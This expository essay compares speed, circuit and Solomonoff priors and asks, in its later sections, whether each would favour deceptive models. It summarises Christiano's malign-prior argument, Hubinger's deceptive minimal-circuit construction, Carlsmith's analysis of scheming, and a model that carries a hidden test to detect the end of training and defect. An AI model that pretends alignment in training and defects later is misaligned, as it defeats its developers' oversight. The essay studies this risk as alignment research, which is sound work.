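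### What alignment writers mean by "speed prior"

Alignment researchers took up speed priors partly in the hope that deceptive models would need more computation than honest ones. These models answer many different inputs, so a speed prior needs some way to combine their running times, such as taking the maximum or the average. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a program that computes a function of seven bits takes 10 steps on 127 of the 128 possible inputs and 1,000 on the last. Its maximum is 1,000 steps, but its average is under 18. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* uses "the speed prior" for a class of priors that includes ones based on both of these measures and on two measures of circuits.

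| Version | What counts as slow | How length enters |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's original | Many steps to print a string | Each bit counts twice |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | Many steps to print a string | Each bit counts once |
| Maximum steps | Many steps on the slowest input | As a separate term, with an adjustable rate |
| Average steps | Many steps on a typical input | As a separate term, with an adjustable rate |
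| Circuit depth | A long chain of gates from input to output | Not at all |
| Circuit size | A large total number of gates | Implicitly, since a list of the gates describes the circuit |

Circuit size differs from the other measures because a large circuit can be fast if many of its gates work at the same time. One reader of Hubinger's post said that calling circuit size and depth speed priors is nonstandard, particularly when contrasting them with a simplicity prior.

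A commenter on an overview of the subject from December 2022 objected that it introduced the speed prior as a potential technique against deceptive models, when the speed prior was a specific idea from 2000, older than the field of AI alignment. The commenter found it confusing that alignment writers had come to use the name for any penalty on computing time, and suggested saying "a speed prior" or "speed priors" for the general idea. Another participant agreed that this was probably better, but added that Schmidhuber's version was still the usual default.

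The results of Filan and colleagues hold for a prior that penalizes a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. They don't carry over to a prior that penalizes every step by one bit. Under that prior, a program that runs for 1,000 steps would receive a time penalty of 1,000 bits instead of about 10.

### When memorising is fastest

Hubinger observes that a strong enough penalty on time selects a lookup table that memorises everything. For example, a program that computes the parity of seven bits with a loop might need 28 steps, four for each bit: read the bit, update the stored value, move the counter and test whether the loop has finished. A table arranged as a branching tree needs only seven steps, because each bit it reads determines which branch to take, and the answer is stored at the end of the last branch.

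The table runs four times as fast as the loop, a difference of two doublings in running time. If the table is 100 bits longer, the variant by Filan and colleagues strongly favors the loop, because the table's speed offsets only two of those bits. The table would be favored only if the penalty per doubling were more than 50 bits. If length didn't count at all, the table would be favored for its speed alone.

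The table is useless for generalisation, because a table with any other answers on the unlabelled inputs is just as fast. Each of the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits has a table that answers within seven reads. A prior that depends only on the running time for the slowest input therefore gives most of these functions nearly the same probability, and a learner that uses it behaves much like the uniform learner, which did no better than chance on unseen inputs. The exceptions are functions that a program can compute without reading every bit.

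A commenter raised this exception against Hubinger. A table with n entries needs a circuit whose depth grows with log n, whereas a function that returns one fixed bit of its input needs only constant depth. A penalty on depth would then favor the right function over the table. Hubinger replied that he was assuming the intended function needs more depth than a table, which he considered a mild assumption for realistic tasks. The commenter also noted that a large table takes up space, so signals take time to cross it. In three dimensions, the time to reach one of n entries grows at least as fast as the cube root of n. A prior that counted wire length would therefore discourage giant tables.

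Weaker penalties can also harm generalisation, even without producing a complete table. Hubinger imagines a model that learns to predict the motion of perfect spheres bouncing in a box. In the training data, the spheres collide almost exclusively with their near neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster program checks only neighbours, but it fails as soon as the spheres begin to mix. Hubinger grants that training data with enough mixing would rule out the shortcut, and that a reasonable combination of speed and simplicity might generalise well.

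A prior that combines program length with running time requires choosing how many bits of length a doubling of time is worth. Dropping length doesn't avoid the choice, because a program can contain any amount of code that it never executes, so infinitely many programs answer within ten steps. If they all had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite and the weights would not form a probability distribution. Hubinger regards circuit size as the best solution, since the number of gates fixes the balance between length and time, although he sees no particular reason why that balance should be the right one.

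## Circuit priors: a penalty on the number of gates

A circuit prior gives a function more weight the fewer gates it takes to compute. A circuit needs gates both to store information and to do computing work. In a *Boolean circuit*, each gate applies a fixed operation such as AND, OR or NOT, and the last gate outputs the answer. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Size measures the total work, because every gate operates exactly once. Depth measures the serial running time if each gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready. For example, a tree of six XOR ("exactly one") gates can compute the parity of seven bits with depth three. No circuit of two-input gates can compute it with fewer gates or less depth, because combining seven bits into one takes at least six gates and a circuit of depth two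 can use only four inputs.

Depth varies little between functions. To compute any function of seven bits, a circuit can compare the input with every string on which the function returns 1. If NOT gates are free, each comparison takes three levels of AND gates, and seven levels of OR gates can combine up to 128 results, so depth ten is always enough. Size varies far more, and it is what "circuit prior" usually refers to. In its simplest form, the prior of a circuit C is

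P(C) ∝ 2^(−c · size(C)),

where c is the charge per gate in bits. The prior of a function is then the total weight of all circuits that compute it or, in a simpler version, the weight of the smallest one.

### Which gates, and what to count

This formula doesn't specify which gates a circuit may contain, and that choice can change the relative weights of two functions. One example is the parity of seven bits and the function that returns 1 only if all seven bits are 1. If both XOR and AND gates are available, each function takes six gates, so they get the same weight. If only AND, OR and NOT gates are available, the all-ones function still takes six, but parity takes 18 plus any NOT gates. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that the parity of n bits takes exactly 3(n − 1) gates when NOT gates aren't counted, a result that *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman,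 2025) builds on. Counting NOT gates raises the number for seven bits to 24. If each additional gate halves a function's weight, the odds in favour of the all-ones function are even when XOR gates are available, 4,096 to one when they aren't, and 262,144 to one when NOT gates are counted too.

Changing the set of two-input gates multiplies circuit size by at most a constant factor, since a few gates of one kind can replace a gate of another. This guarantee is weaker than the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, where changing the machine only adds a constant. If all circuit sizes triple, prior odds of a thousand to one become a billion to one.

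One can also count the connections between gates. For two-input gates this makes little difference, because each gate has at most two incoming connections. It matters for *threshold gates*, which add up weighted inputs and return 1 if the sum reaches a set level. One threshold gate can compute the majority of a thousand bits, so counting only gates would assign this function the same size as the AND of two bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe circuits of threshold gates as a discrete analogue of neural networks. For networks with continuous weights, Musat (2026) reports in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that Arthur Jacot proved in 2025 that circuit size is related to the overall magnitude of the weights. A third option, which Allender gives in *Vaughan Jones, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the New Complexity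 Landscape around Circuit Minimization*, is to measure the length of the circuit's written description.

That option solves a problem with the formula. The weights of all circuits must have a finite total, and no fixed penalty per gate achieves this. Even the circuits in which each gate takes the previous gate's output and one other earlier value are too numerous. The i-th gate has at least i choices for that other value, so there are at least 1 × 2 × … × s = s! such circuits with s gates. For any penalty c per gate, s! eventually outgrows 2^(cs), so the total is infinite.

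To describe a circuit, one can list its gates and give the operation and the two sources of each. There are 16 operations on two bits, which takes 4 bits to specify, and each source is one of the n inputs or s gates. The list therefore takes

s · (4 + 2 log₂(n + s)) bits,

which is of order s log s for large circuits. If each circuit gets the weight 2 to the power of minus this length, and a self-delimiting code for s precedes the list, Kraft's inequality keeps the total at or below 1. A gate then costs more in a large circuit, because there are more places its inputs could come from. With 20 input bits, the charge is about 18 bits per gate in a circuit of 100 gates and 34 bits per gate in a circuit of 30,000.

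### Shannon's counting argument

In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that almost all Boolean functions of n bits need circuits with at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. He did this by comparing the number of small circuits with the number of functions. A function of 20 bits has a table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. By the formula above, a circuit of 30,000 gates takes about 1,012,400 bits to describe, so there are at most about 2^1,012,400 of these circuits, and each computes only one function. This count also covers smaller circuits, since they can be padded with idle gates. Fewer than one in 2^36,000 of the functions therefore has a circuit of 30,000 gates or fewer.

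The argument proves that nearly all functions are hard, but it doesn't identify any of them. The best lower bound proved for a function in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, is about 5n gates for n input bits, according to Carmosino and colleagues. For 20 bits that is roughly 100 gates, whereas nearly every function needs more than 30,000.

Shannon's count also shows why a small fixed penalty per gate fails even for a single input length, where the number of functions is finite and the prior can be normalised. A refined lookup table can compute any function of 20 bits with about 200,000 gates. At one bit per gate, the penalty therefore reduces the weight of even the most complex function by a factor of only about 2^200,000, which is far too little to offset the number of functions, 2^1,048,576. Functions with circuits of 20,000 gates or fewer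 would together receive less than one part in 2^200,000 of the prior. Most of the functions that fit a training set would still be nearly patternless, so a learner with this prior would usually do little better than guess on new inputs. To favour small circuits effectively, the penalty per gate has to grow with the number of ways to connect the gate.

Because small circuits are so rare, one that fits a large data set is unlikely to do so by accident. Goldberg and colleagues present a theorem from 1987 that makes this precise. Suppose a learner returns a circuit with at most 100 gates that fits m independent examples of a 20-bit function. A circuit that is wrong on more than 5% of inputs fits all m examples with probability at most 0.95^m. There are at most about 2^1,781 circuits with at most 100 gates, so with 24,800 examples the probability that any circuit this inaccurate fits them all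 is below 1%. But the theorem depends only on the number of candidates, so an arbitrary list of 2^1,781 functions would have the same guarantee, provided that one of them fits the data.

### From running time to gates

A program can reuse the same instructions, but a circuit needs new gates for every repetition. One can turn a program into a circuit by *unrolling* it. The most direct method includes a new copy of the machine's entire tape for every step. Each cell's next content depends only on the cell itself, its neighbours and, if the machine is reading there, the machine's internal state, so a fixed number of gates can compute it. A run of T steps reaches at most about T cells, so the circuit has on the order of T² gates.

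Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer showed in 1979 that about T log T gates are enough to simulate a program that runs for T steps. Their method rearranges the program so that it visits the same cells in the same order on every input. Each step can change only the cells being visited, and their positions are known in advance, so each step takes a fixed number of gates. The rearrangement lengthens the run by a factor of about log T.

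A short program with a long loop therefore has a small penalty under the Solomonoff prior but can have a very large one under a circuit prior. However, a circuit prior over functions counts only the gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function, and the unrolled program gives only an upper limit on that number. For example, the parity program that wastes a million steps before answering unrolls into many millions of gates, nearly all of them useless, but a circuit of six gates also computes parity.

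In the other direction, a circuit of s gates becomes a program that lists the gates and evaluates them one by one. The program has a length of about s log s bits and a running time only somewhat longer than s steps. A function with a small circuit thus always has a program that is fairly short and fairly fast. Allender describes a measure of program complexity that matches this, called KT. It is the smallest possible sum of length and running time,

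KT(x) = min [ℓ(p) + t], over all programs p that compute any requested bit of x within t steps.

For the truth table of a function, each requested bit is the function's output on one input, and KT tracks ordinary circuit size reasonably closely. Levin's Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time, so an extra million steps can add a million to KT but at most about 20 to Kt. Kt tracks the size of a much more powerful kind of circuit, which also has gates that can solve, in a single operation, any problem an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time. The speed priors of Schmidhuber and of Filan and colleagues are built on the same logarithm, so they are a poor substitute for a circuit prior.

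Circuits also differ from programs in that each circuit accepts inputs of only one length. A loop that computes parity works for seven bits or seven thousand, but the circuit with six XOR gates takes exactly seven. Complexity theorists therefore use a *circuit family*, which has one circuit for each input length, and the circuits need not resemble one another. A learner with a Solomonoff prior that sees parity on short strings can extend the rule to longer ones, but a circuit prior over functions of seven bits does not allow this because it assigns no probabilities to functions of eight.

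### Finding the smallest circuit

Fixed-length circuits always stop, so a computer can in principle go through them in order of size and evaluate each one. A circuit prior for a given input length is therefore computable, unlike the Solomonoff prior. But the search is infeasible beyond very small sizes. Even with seven inputs and 14 two-input gates, there are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose the gates one after another.

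The *minimum circuit size problem*, or MCSP, is to decide whether a function has a circuit of at most s gates, given its complete truth table. The problem is in NP, since checking a proposed circuit takes only on the order of s × 2ⁿ operations (*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for the Minimum Circuit Size Problem*, 2023). For 30,000 gates and 20 input bits that is about 30 billion, which is manageable. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the circuit. Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai showed in 2000 that an efficient method would rule out secure one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them (recalled in Jackman, *XOR-SE in PTIME*, 2026). From a one-way function, cryptographers can construct functions that have small circuits but look random to every efficient test. Truly random functions need huge circuits, so a fast method for MCSP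 would distinguish the two.

Whether MCSP is also *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, has been open since the 1970s. Levin reportedly delayed publishing his work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include a proof that it is (Hirahara, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*). A proof would normally translate logical formulas into truth tables so that a formula without a solution becomes a function without a small circuit. It would therefore construct provably hard functions, and researchers are very bad at doing that, as the bound of 5n gates shows. There is some evidence that MCSP is NP-hard. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango) supports this with a result in a setting where a shared random function is available. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few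 Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) reports that Hirahara and Ilango proved in 2025, under strong assumptions, that even approximating the minimum size to within a constant factor is NP-hard. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that NP-hardness proofs for approximate versions cannot use translations that also convert the solutions of one problem into solutions of the other.

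A learner never sees the complete truth table, and its version of the problem, *partial MCSP*, is better understood. Some labels are missing, and the circuit may return anything there. Hirahara gives the example of a function of two bits with the table 0, ∗, 1, ∗, where an asterisk marks a missing label. The smallest circuit that fits returns the first bit and needs no gates. Ilango, Bruno Loff and Igor Oliveira proved in 2020 that this problem is NP-hard when the input is a list of labelled examples, and Hirahara proved it in 2022 for full tables with gaps, using randomised translations. He also showed that approximating the minimum size to within a small factor that grows slowly with the size of the table is still NP-hard.

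Allowing larger errors doesn't always make the task easy either. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) studies *monotone* circuits, which contain AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. It shows that if a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve, even for randomised algorithms, then for any fixed c above 1, it takes more than polynomial time to distinguish examples that a monotone formula of size n fits from examples that no monotone circuit of size n^c fits.

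These results imply that if some polynomial-time version of SGD found the smallest fitting circuit for every data set, it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few computer scientists believe possible. But a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easier on the data sets people actually use, so SGD might still favour small circuits on many of those. Whether developers should want this depends partly on whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive.

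### Three candidates for the same data

An invented example shows how far the penalties can disagree. Every 40-bit number encodes a puzzle, and its label is 1 if the puzzle has a solution. The training set contains the labels of puzzles 0 to 19,999. Three programs match all of them:

- A brute-force search tries about a million possible solutions and spends about a thousand steps on each. It has 200 bits, takes 2³⁰ steps and is right about every puzzle.
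- A tailored algorithm exploits a regularity that all the training puzzles share. It has 400 bits, takes 2¹⁰ steps and gives wrong answers to some puzzles that lack the regularity.
- A lookup table stores the 20,000 labels and finds the right one in 2⁵ steps by reading the last 15 bits of the number. For puzzle 50,000 it returns the label of puzzle 17,232, which ends in the same 15 bits.

If the constant in the T log T rule is 1, unrolling the search gives about 2³⁰ × 30 gates, or 32 billion, and unrolling the tailored algorithm gives about 2¹⁰ × 10, or 10,000. The rule doesn't apply to the table, because the program reads only a tiny part of the table's 20,000 bits in its 32 steps, but a circuit must contain all of them. According to the bounds that Carmosino and colleagues list, a circuit that selects one of many values takes about two gates per value. The stored labels are constants, so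 the lowest level of the selection needs no gates, which leaves about 20,000 gates.

| Penalty | Search | Algorithm | Table | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length, in bits | 200 | 400 | 20,000 | Search |
| Length + log₂ of running time | 230 | 410 | 20,005 | Search |
| Length + running time | about 1.07 billion | 1,424 | 20,032 | Algorithm |
| Number of gates | about 32 billion | about 10,000 | about 20,000 | Algorithm |
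| Serial running time, in steps | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 2⁵ | Table |

All three programs fit the data, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds. The Solomonoff prior favours the search over the algorithm by 2²⁰⁰ to one, while a prior with a penalty of even one bit per gate favours the algorithm by a factor with billions of digits.

The algorithm is neither the shortest nor the fastest of the three, so it can rank first only if length and running time both count. The search is 200 bits shorter than the algorithm, but its running time is 20 doublings longer, so the algorithm ranks above it only when the penalty exceeds 10 bits per doubling. The usual logarithmic penalty of one bit per doubling therefore leaves the Solomonoff ranking unchanged. Above 3,920 bits per doubling, the table ranks first. If the penalty is instead proportional to the number of steps, the algorithm ranks first over a very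 wide range of rates, from about one bit per five million steps to 20 bits per step.

Counting gates still involves choosing a rate, because the count depends on how the circuit is constructed. The algorithm's estimated gate count is only a factor of two below the table's. If unrolling the algorithm took three gates for each one in the estimate, it would need about 30,000, more than the table, unless someone found a smaller circuit for the algorithm's function.

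## Would these priors favour deceptive models?

A deceptive model and an honest one can fit the same training data equally well. Their posterior odds then equal their prior odds, as with the three puzzle programs, so each prior favours whichever model it penalises less.

### Agents inside short programs

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior is *malign*. He meant that some programs with substantial weight contain reasoning agents who predict well in order to influence whoever relies on the prior. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument at length. It rests on five premises:

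1. A short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws, since the prior does not charge for running time.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings with goals evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
3. The beings discover that their physics is simple. They infer that their universe contributes to the predictions of anyone, anywhere, who uses a Solomonoff prior.
4. They can control the place from which the program reads its output. They use it to predict someone else's observations correctly until an important decision depends on the next prediction.
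5. No honest program that predicts those observations equally well is much shorter.

For the first premise, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. The rule takes about six bytes in the most favourable programming language. He allows eight more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for an instruction to read a certain cell at certain times. The total is 16 bytes, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 plausible. He guesses that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information.

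The argument depends most on the fifth premise. An honest program might simulate our universe, but it must also specify which camera or keyboard the data come from, and that can take many bits. The program with the agents need not contain this location, because the agents work out for themselves whose data to predict. However, they have to divide their effort among many possible users, and each division reduces their weight. Xu guesses that they would ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, keeping those whose reference machine gives their own universe a short description, and all but one in a thousand decisions. Together these choices would improve their predictions where it matters by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. Nobody has calculated whether that is enough to overtake the best honest program.

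One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then stops doing so must be longer than one that continues. This was true of "print eight 1s, then 0s for ever", which needed four bits more than "print 1s for ever". Xu replies that a program simulating a universe needs no extra instruction to deviate, because the universe's inhabitants decide when to do so. A second objection is that agents with opposing aims might cancel each other out. Xu answers that one simple universe may dominate, or that a hundred civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%, a penalty of less than seven bits each.

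The fourth premise drew a more technical objection. In a discussion under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic imagined a Turing machine with 80 instructions, each of which writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing. The inhabitants might infer everything about their physics, but the output rule has no effect on anything they can observe. Intelligence would not help them, because they would have no evidence for choosing among the 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possible rules. Christiano replied that an honest program faces the same difficulty, since very few output rules read off a particular camera, which nobody built with the underlying machine in mind. A civilisation can ignore the rules it cannot affect and prepare for many of the others at once, for instance by writing its message in enormous clumps of matter. This seems a good answer to the claim that the inhabitants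 could not influence the output. It still leaves open how the fraction of rules they can influence compares with the fraction that read off the camera. Both fractions are very small, and neither side has computed them.

In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) raised a different problem, which is that the agents must understand the prior well enough to control it, although they live inside one of the programs it sums over. The argument therefore requires that using the prior take a different amount of computing power from understanding it. One reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

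In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff's definition does not assume that the predictor is a physical object inside the universe it predicts. He regards this as an opening for manipulation, though he still has many reservations. A reader replied that nobody has turned the argument into a proof, and that it may not apply to the computable approximations that people would actually use.

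### A shorter goal

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* summarises a second way that any method that selects simple programs could go wrong, which doesn't involve a simulated universe. For a sufficiently complex task, the shortest program may be a general optimiser, meaning one that searches for actions that serve some goal. An optimiser with almost any long-term goal has a reason to perform well in training, because otherwise training would change it. The intended goal is only one of the possible goals and may be complicated, so the shortest program probably has a different one.

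In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asked how much description length a simpler goal would save. He considered a network with a trillion weights and assumed that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the network represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million weights on average, so leaving one out would typically save at most a millionth of the network's weights.

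Even that overstates the saving, since a deceptive model also has to understand what its developers want in order to imitate it. Both models contain the concept, and the honest one only needs a *pointer* that marks it as the goal. A 50-bit pointer can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts. If each bit takes one weight, the simplest possible goal saves at most about 50 weights out of a trillion. Carlsmith thinks other influences on training could easily outweigh so small a difference. If it did matter, he notes, the implications would be odd, since a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because hydrogen was the easiest thing to point at.

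Carlsmith's estimate concerns training, and the Solomonoff prior is far more sensitive to program length. Under that prior, a saving of 50 bits multiplies a program's weight by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, however long the rest of the program is. But 50 bits is only about six characters of text, so if the deceptive model needs even one extra line of code to reason about when to defect, it loses this advantage. Hubinger's version of the argument assumes that the deceptive and non-deceptive models share the same knowledge and search procedure and differ only in their goals. Carlsmith doubts this, because the reasoning behind deception may need machinery of its own. Whether the prior favours deception depends on whether a general optimiser would already need that machinery for its task.

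### The smallest circuit

Christiano attributed the trouble with Solomonoff's prior to "too much compute", and in 2018 he asked whether selecting the smallest circuit that solves a problem would avoid it. *Open question* calls the harmful agent a *daemon*. Suppose 1,000 gates of a circuit compute whether to predict well, and another 10,000 make the prediction. In training, the first part always outputs "yes". Replacing it with a constant "yes" removes 1,000 gates and gives a circuit that behaves the same in training but can never choose to predict badly, so the original was not minimal.

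This reasoning assumes the two parts can be separated, but the same gates in a circuit might serve both purposes. Christiano points out that someone could even scramble a daemon cryptographically, so that no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller circuit. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to establish its existence without showing how to find it. He also lacked a precise definition of a daemon. He suspected the smallest circuits are safe, but thought the question had little direct importance because nearly all realistic learning methods also strongly favour simplicity.

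Hubinger's answer in 2019 was a construction. Let V_T(π) be the average reward that a circuit π earns on a task T. Take a set of tasks and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over the whole set reaches some threshold B. Hubinger makes two assumptions:

- π_learn solves each task by searching for a model that performs well and then running it.
- On at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive model.

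He then merges the set into a single task T*. Each episode of T* begins with a random draw of one of the original tasks and stays within it. Hence

V_T*(π) = the average of V_T(π) over all tasks T in the set.

A circuit reaches B on T* exactly when it reaches B on the set, so π_learn is again the smallest circuit that reaches B on T*. π_learn runs a deceptive model whenever the bad task is drawn.

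The proof is correct, but it needs only the premise that the smallest circuit for the set is deceptive on some member, which is nearly the conclusion. It does not use the first assumption. As a commenter observed, it also uses no property of deception, so it would work equally well with any other description in place of "deceptive". The search matters because it gives a reason to believe the premise. A procedure that finds models quickly need not find models that run quickly. If it tends to find simple ones, and simple ones tend to be deceptive, then the penalty on the outer circuit does not protect against the inner model.

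Critics therefore questioned whether the smallest circuit would learn at all, since it could store the finished solutions instead. Hubinger replied that storage grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure has a fixed size. If the learner took ten million gates and each stored solution took 1,000, the learner would be smaller for any set of more than 10,000 tasks. One critic agreed that storing every solution would eventually take more gates than the alternatives, but expected the smallest circuit to be a collection of good direct heuristics with no general search.

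The reply about storage works better for circuits than for programs. *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) discusses the same objection, and Christiano commented there that a circuit, unlike a program, cannot store a big table and use only part of it. He basically agreed that, for programs that can do this, a table is always faster than learning. The 2019 construction therefore concerns circuit size and does not automatically extend to running time.

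Hubinger did not identify an actual task on which the smallest circuit is deceptive, and his result does not establish how common such tasks are. He noted that the circuit is in a sense doing its best to solve the problem, and that the danger comes from the model it finds. If the outer penalty could also make the inner search look for small circuits, the counterexample might fail. How to do this was an open problem, but he allowed that computational penalties could be part of a solution. In a 2024 comment he was more pessimistic, though he offered no new proof. He had once thought that a circuit prior might rule out deceptive models but no longer believed it, and finding any prior that does so seemed to him well out of reach.

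### The time that deception takes

A deceptive model has to do everything an honest one does to perform the task. It also has to work out that performing well serves its own goal and check whether it is time to defect. A penalty on running time should therefore disfavour deceptive models. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) builds on this argument and compares three kinds of model to argue for a tuned mixture of penalties on running time and complexity.

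| Model | What it stores | Extra work on each input | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | How to identify the intended goal | None | Medium | Shortest |
| Deceptive, with a built-in test | The same, another goal and a test for the end of training | Runs the test | Longest | Slightly longer |
| Deceptive, from first principles | The simplest possible goal | Works out that it should pretend, and what the intended goal is | Shortest | Longest |

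The built-in test might look for the factors of a famous 2,048-bit number, which developers cannot supply during training. A model of this kind is both longer and slower than the honest one, so it loses under any mixture. The model that reasons from first principles is shorter than the honest one but slower. Let Δℓ be the number of bits it saves, Δt the number of extra steps it takes, and r the penalty per step in bits. The honest model ranks higher if

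r · Δt > Δℓ.

The post's author expects this to hold for most reasonable values of r, because storing a fact should usually incur a smaller penalty than rediscovering it through a search that also considers many wrong answers. As evidence, the post cites chess programs, in which a few years of human improvements to the stored heuristics help as much as an exponential increase in computing power. The author calls the intuition vague. To apply the penalty, developers would give a network few passes over each input and slowly raise the number until the network performs well.

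Carlsmith supposes that, in a network with fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, or about 0.1% of the computation. His rough upper limit for the share of weights that a simpler goal saves is 0.0001%, so he guesses that the extra computation is the larger effect. Looking for a safe moment to defect could take even more computation, particularly if developers keep setting traps. But he allows that both differences may be noise, and that a model might do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task.

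With these figures, the result depends on the form of the time penalty. If the deceptive model takes ten extra steps and the honest model needs a 50-bit pointer, a penalty proportional to the number of steps favours the honest model above five bits per step. In the puzzle example, such a rate still ranked the tailored algorithm ahead of the lookup table. The speed priors of Schmidhuber and of Filan and colleagues use the logarithm of running time, so lengthening a run by 0.1% adds only 0.0014 bits. The penalty would have to be about 35,000 bits per doubling of running time to outweigh the pointer, but the lookup table in the puzzle example already won above 3,920. A logarithmic penalty is also mild on simulated universes, since a run of 10¹⁰⁰ steps adds only 332 bits.

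The answer also depends on how the running times for different inputs are combined. If only the slowest input is penalised, a model can scheme on all the easier ones without penalty as long as its time on them stays below that maximum, whereas a penalty on the average counts every step.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, written eight weeks before the proposal, Hubinger grants that deception takes extra time but sees three problems with the speed prior. One is that any usable speed prior must also penalise length to avoid selecting lookup tables, which makes it hard to know whether the honest model's speed outweighs its additional length. The proposal addresses this problem with its condition on r, but includes no measurement of r for any network.

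His second problem is memory. A deceptive model could work out what its developers want once, store the answer and look it up from then on. The 2022 proposal acknowledges that a speed penalty may have no effect on networks that carry memories from one episode to the next. Carlsmith observes that if the answer has to be stored in the weights instead, it may take up the same kind of space as a stored goal, so the deceptive model would lose the advantage of being shorter. He adds that training might then keep the answer and discard the goal that led to it.

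The third problem, the one from 2019, is that the fastest program may itself learn while running, and a fast search will probably find algorithms that are simple and therefore easy to find. The prior that determines the final behaviour would then resemble a simplicity prior, whatever penalty the developers had applied to the outer search. Carauleanu suggests avoiding this by making the training loss penalise all computation, including the inner model's, so that training can modify the inner search until it produces faster models. Hubinger himself notes that the problem is not specific to speed priors, since the shortest search procedure need not look for the shortest programs either.

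He also worries that a strong speed penalty would make models worse at their tasks. In experiments on *double descent*, error on new data peaks at about the smallest network size that can fit the training set, then falls again for larger networks. Selecting the smallest network that fits would therefore select one with error near that peak. The objection applies much less to a penalty on serial time than to one on total computation, because networks of very different depths can perform about equally well.

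### What follows for the priors themselves

No one has proved that any of the three priors makes deceptive models improbable, or that any makes them probable on a realistic task. The argument from simulated agents shows that accurate past predictions are not enough to make the Solomonoff prior trustworthy, but the size of the risk depends on description lengths that are only guesses. For ordinary models, a penalty on length favours deception if general competence already includes the reasoning that deception requires. A penalty on time works against deception unless the model can store its conclusions with little added penalty or runs a learning process of its own. A penalty on circuit size applies to both stored information and reasoning, at a rate that nobody chose with deception in mind.

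The differences are also small relative to the models' total length or running time, perhaps tens of bits or a few steps. Even these would produce enormous odds under an exact prior, but a training method that follows the prior only loosely might not respond to them at all.

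## The prior of a randomly initialised network

An ordinary network's prior comes from its architecture and the distribution of its starting weights. The parameter-function map takes each setting θ of the weights to a function f_θ, so a random draw of weights is also a random draw of a function. The *network prior* P(f) is the probability that this draw yields the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

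where p(θ) is the probability density of the weights, and the bracketed term is 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. In other words, P(f) is the volume of the region of weight space that computes f, counting each part of the region in proportion to p(θ). To estimate it, one draws weights many times and counts how often each function comes up. No training takes place.

*Flatness* measures how little the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a particular solution, and it differs from the volume of a region. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive total input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. In such a network, one can double the weights and biases that feed into a layer and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing the function. This changes the flatness at the solution but not P(f). Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021),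 in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, found that flatness and P(f) nevertheless correlate fairly well across the 1,000 seven-bit functions that SGD reached most often.

### Even weights, uneven functions

A *perceptron*, the simplest neural network, shows why randomly drawn weights can make some functions more likely than others, even when the draw favours neither weight and neither sign. With two input bits and no threshold, it returns 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Each is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and either may have the larger absolute value.

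| Weights | Function | Inputs that get a 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | Always 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1 only on 10 | 1 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1 only on 01 | 1 | 1/8 |
| w₂ negative, w₁ positive and larger in size | Return the first bit | 2 | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive and larger in size | Return the second bit | 2 | 1/8 |
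| Both positive | 0 only on 00 | 3 | 1/4 |

Of the 16 functions of two bits, two have probability 1/4 each, four have probability 1/8 each, and the other ten have probability zero. Yet if we group the functions with nonzero probability by how many inputs they map to 1, each of the four groups has a total probability of 1/4.

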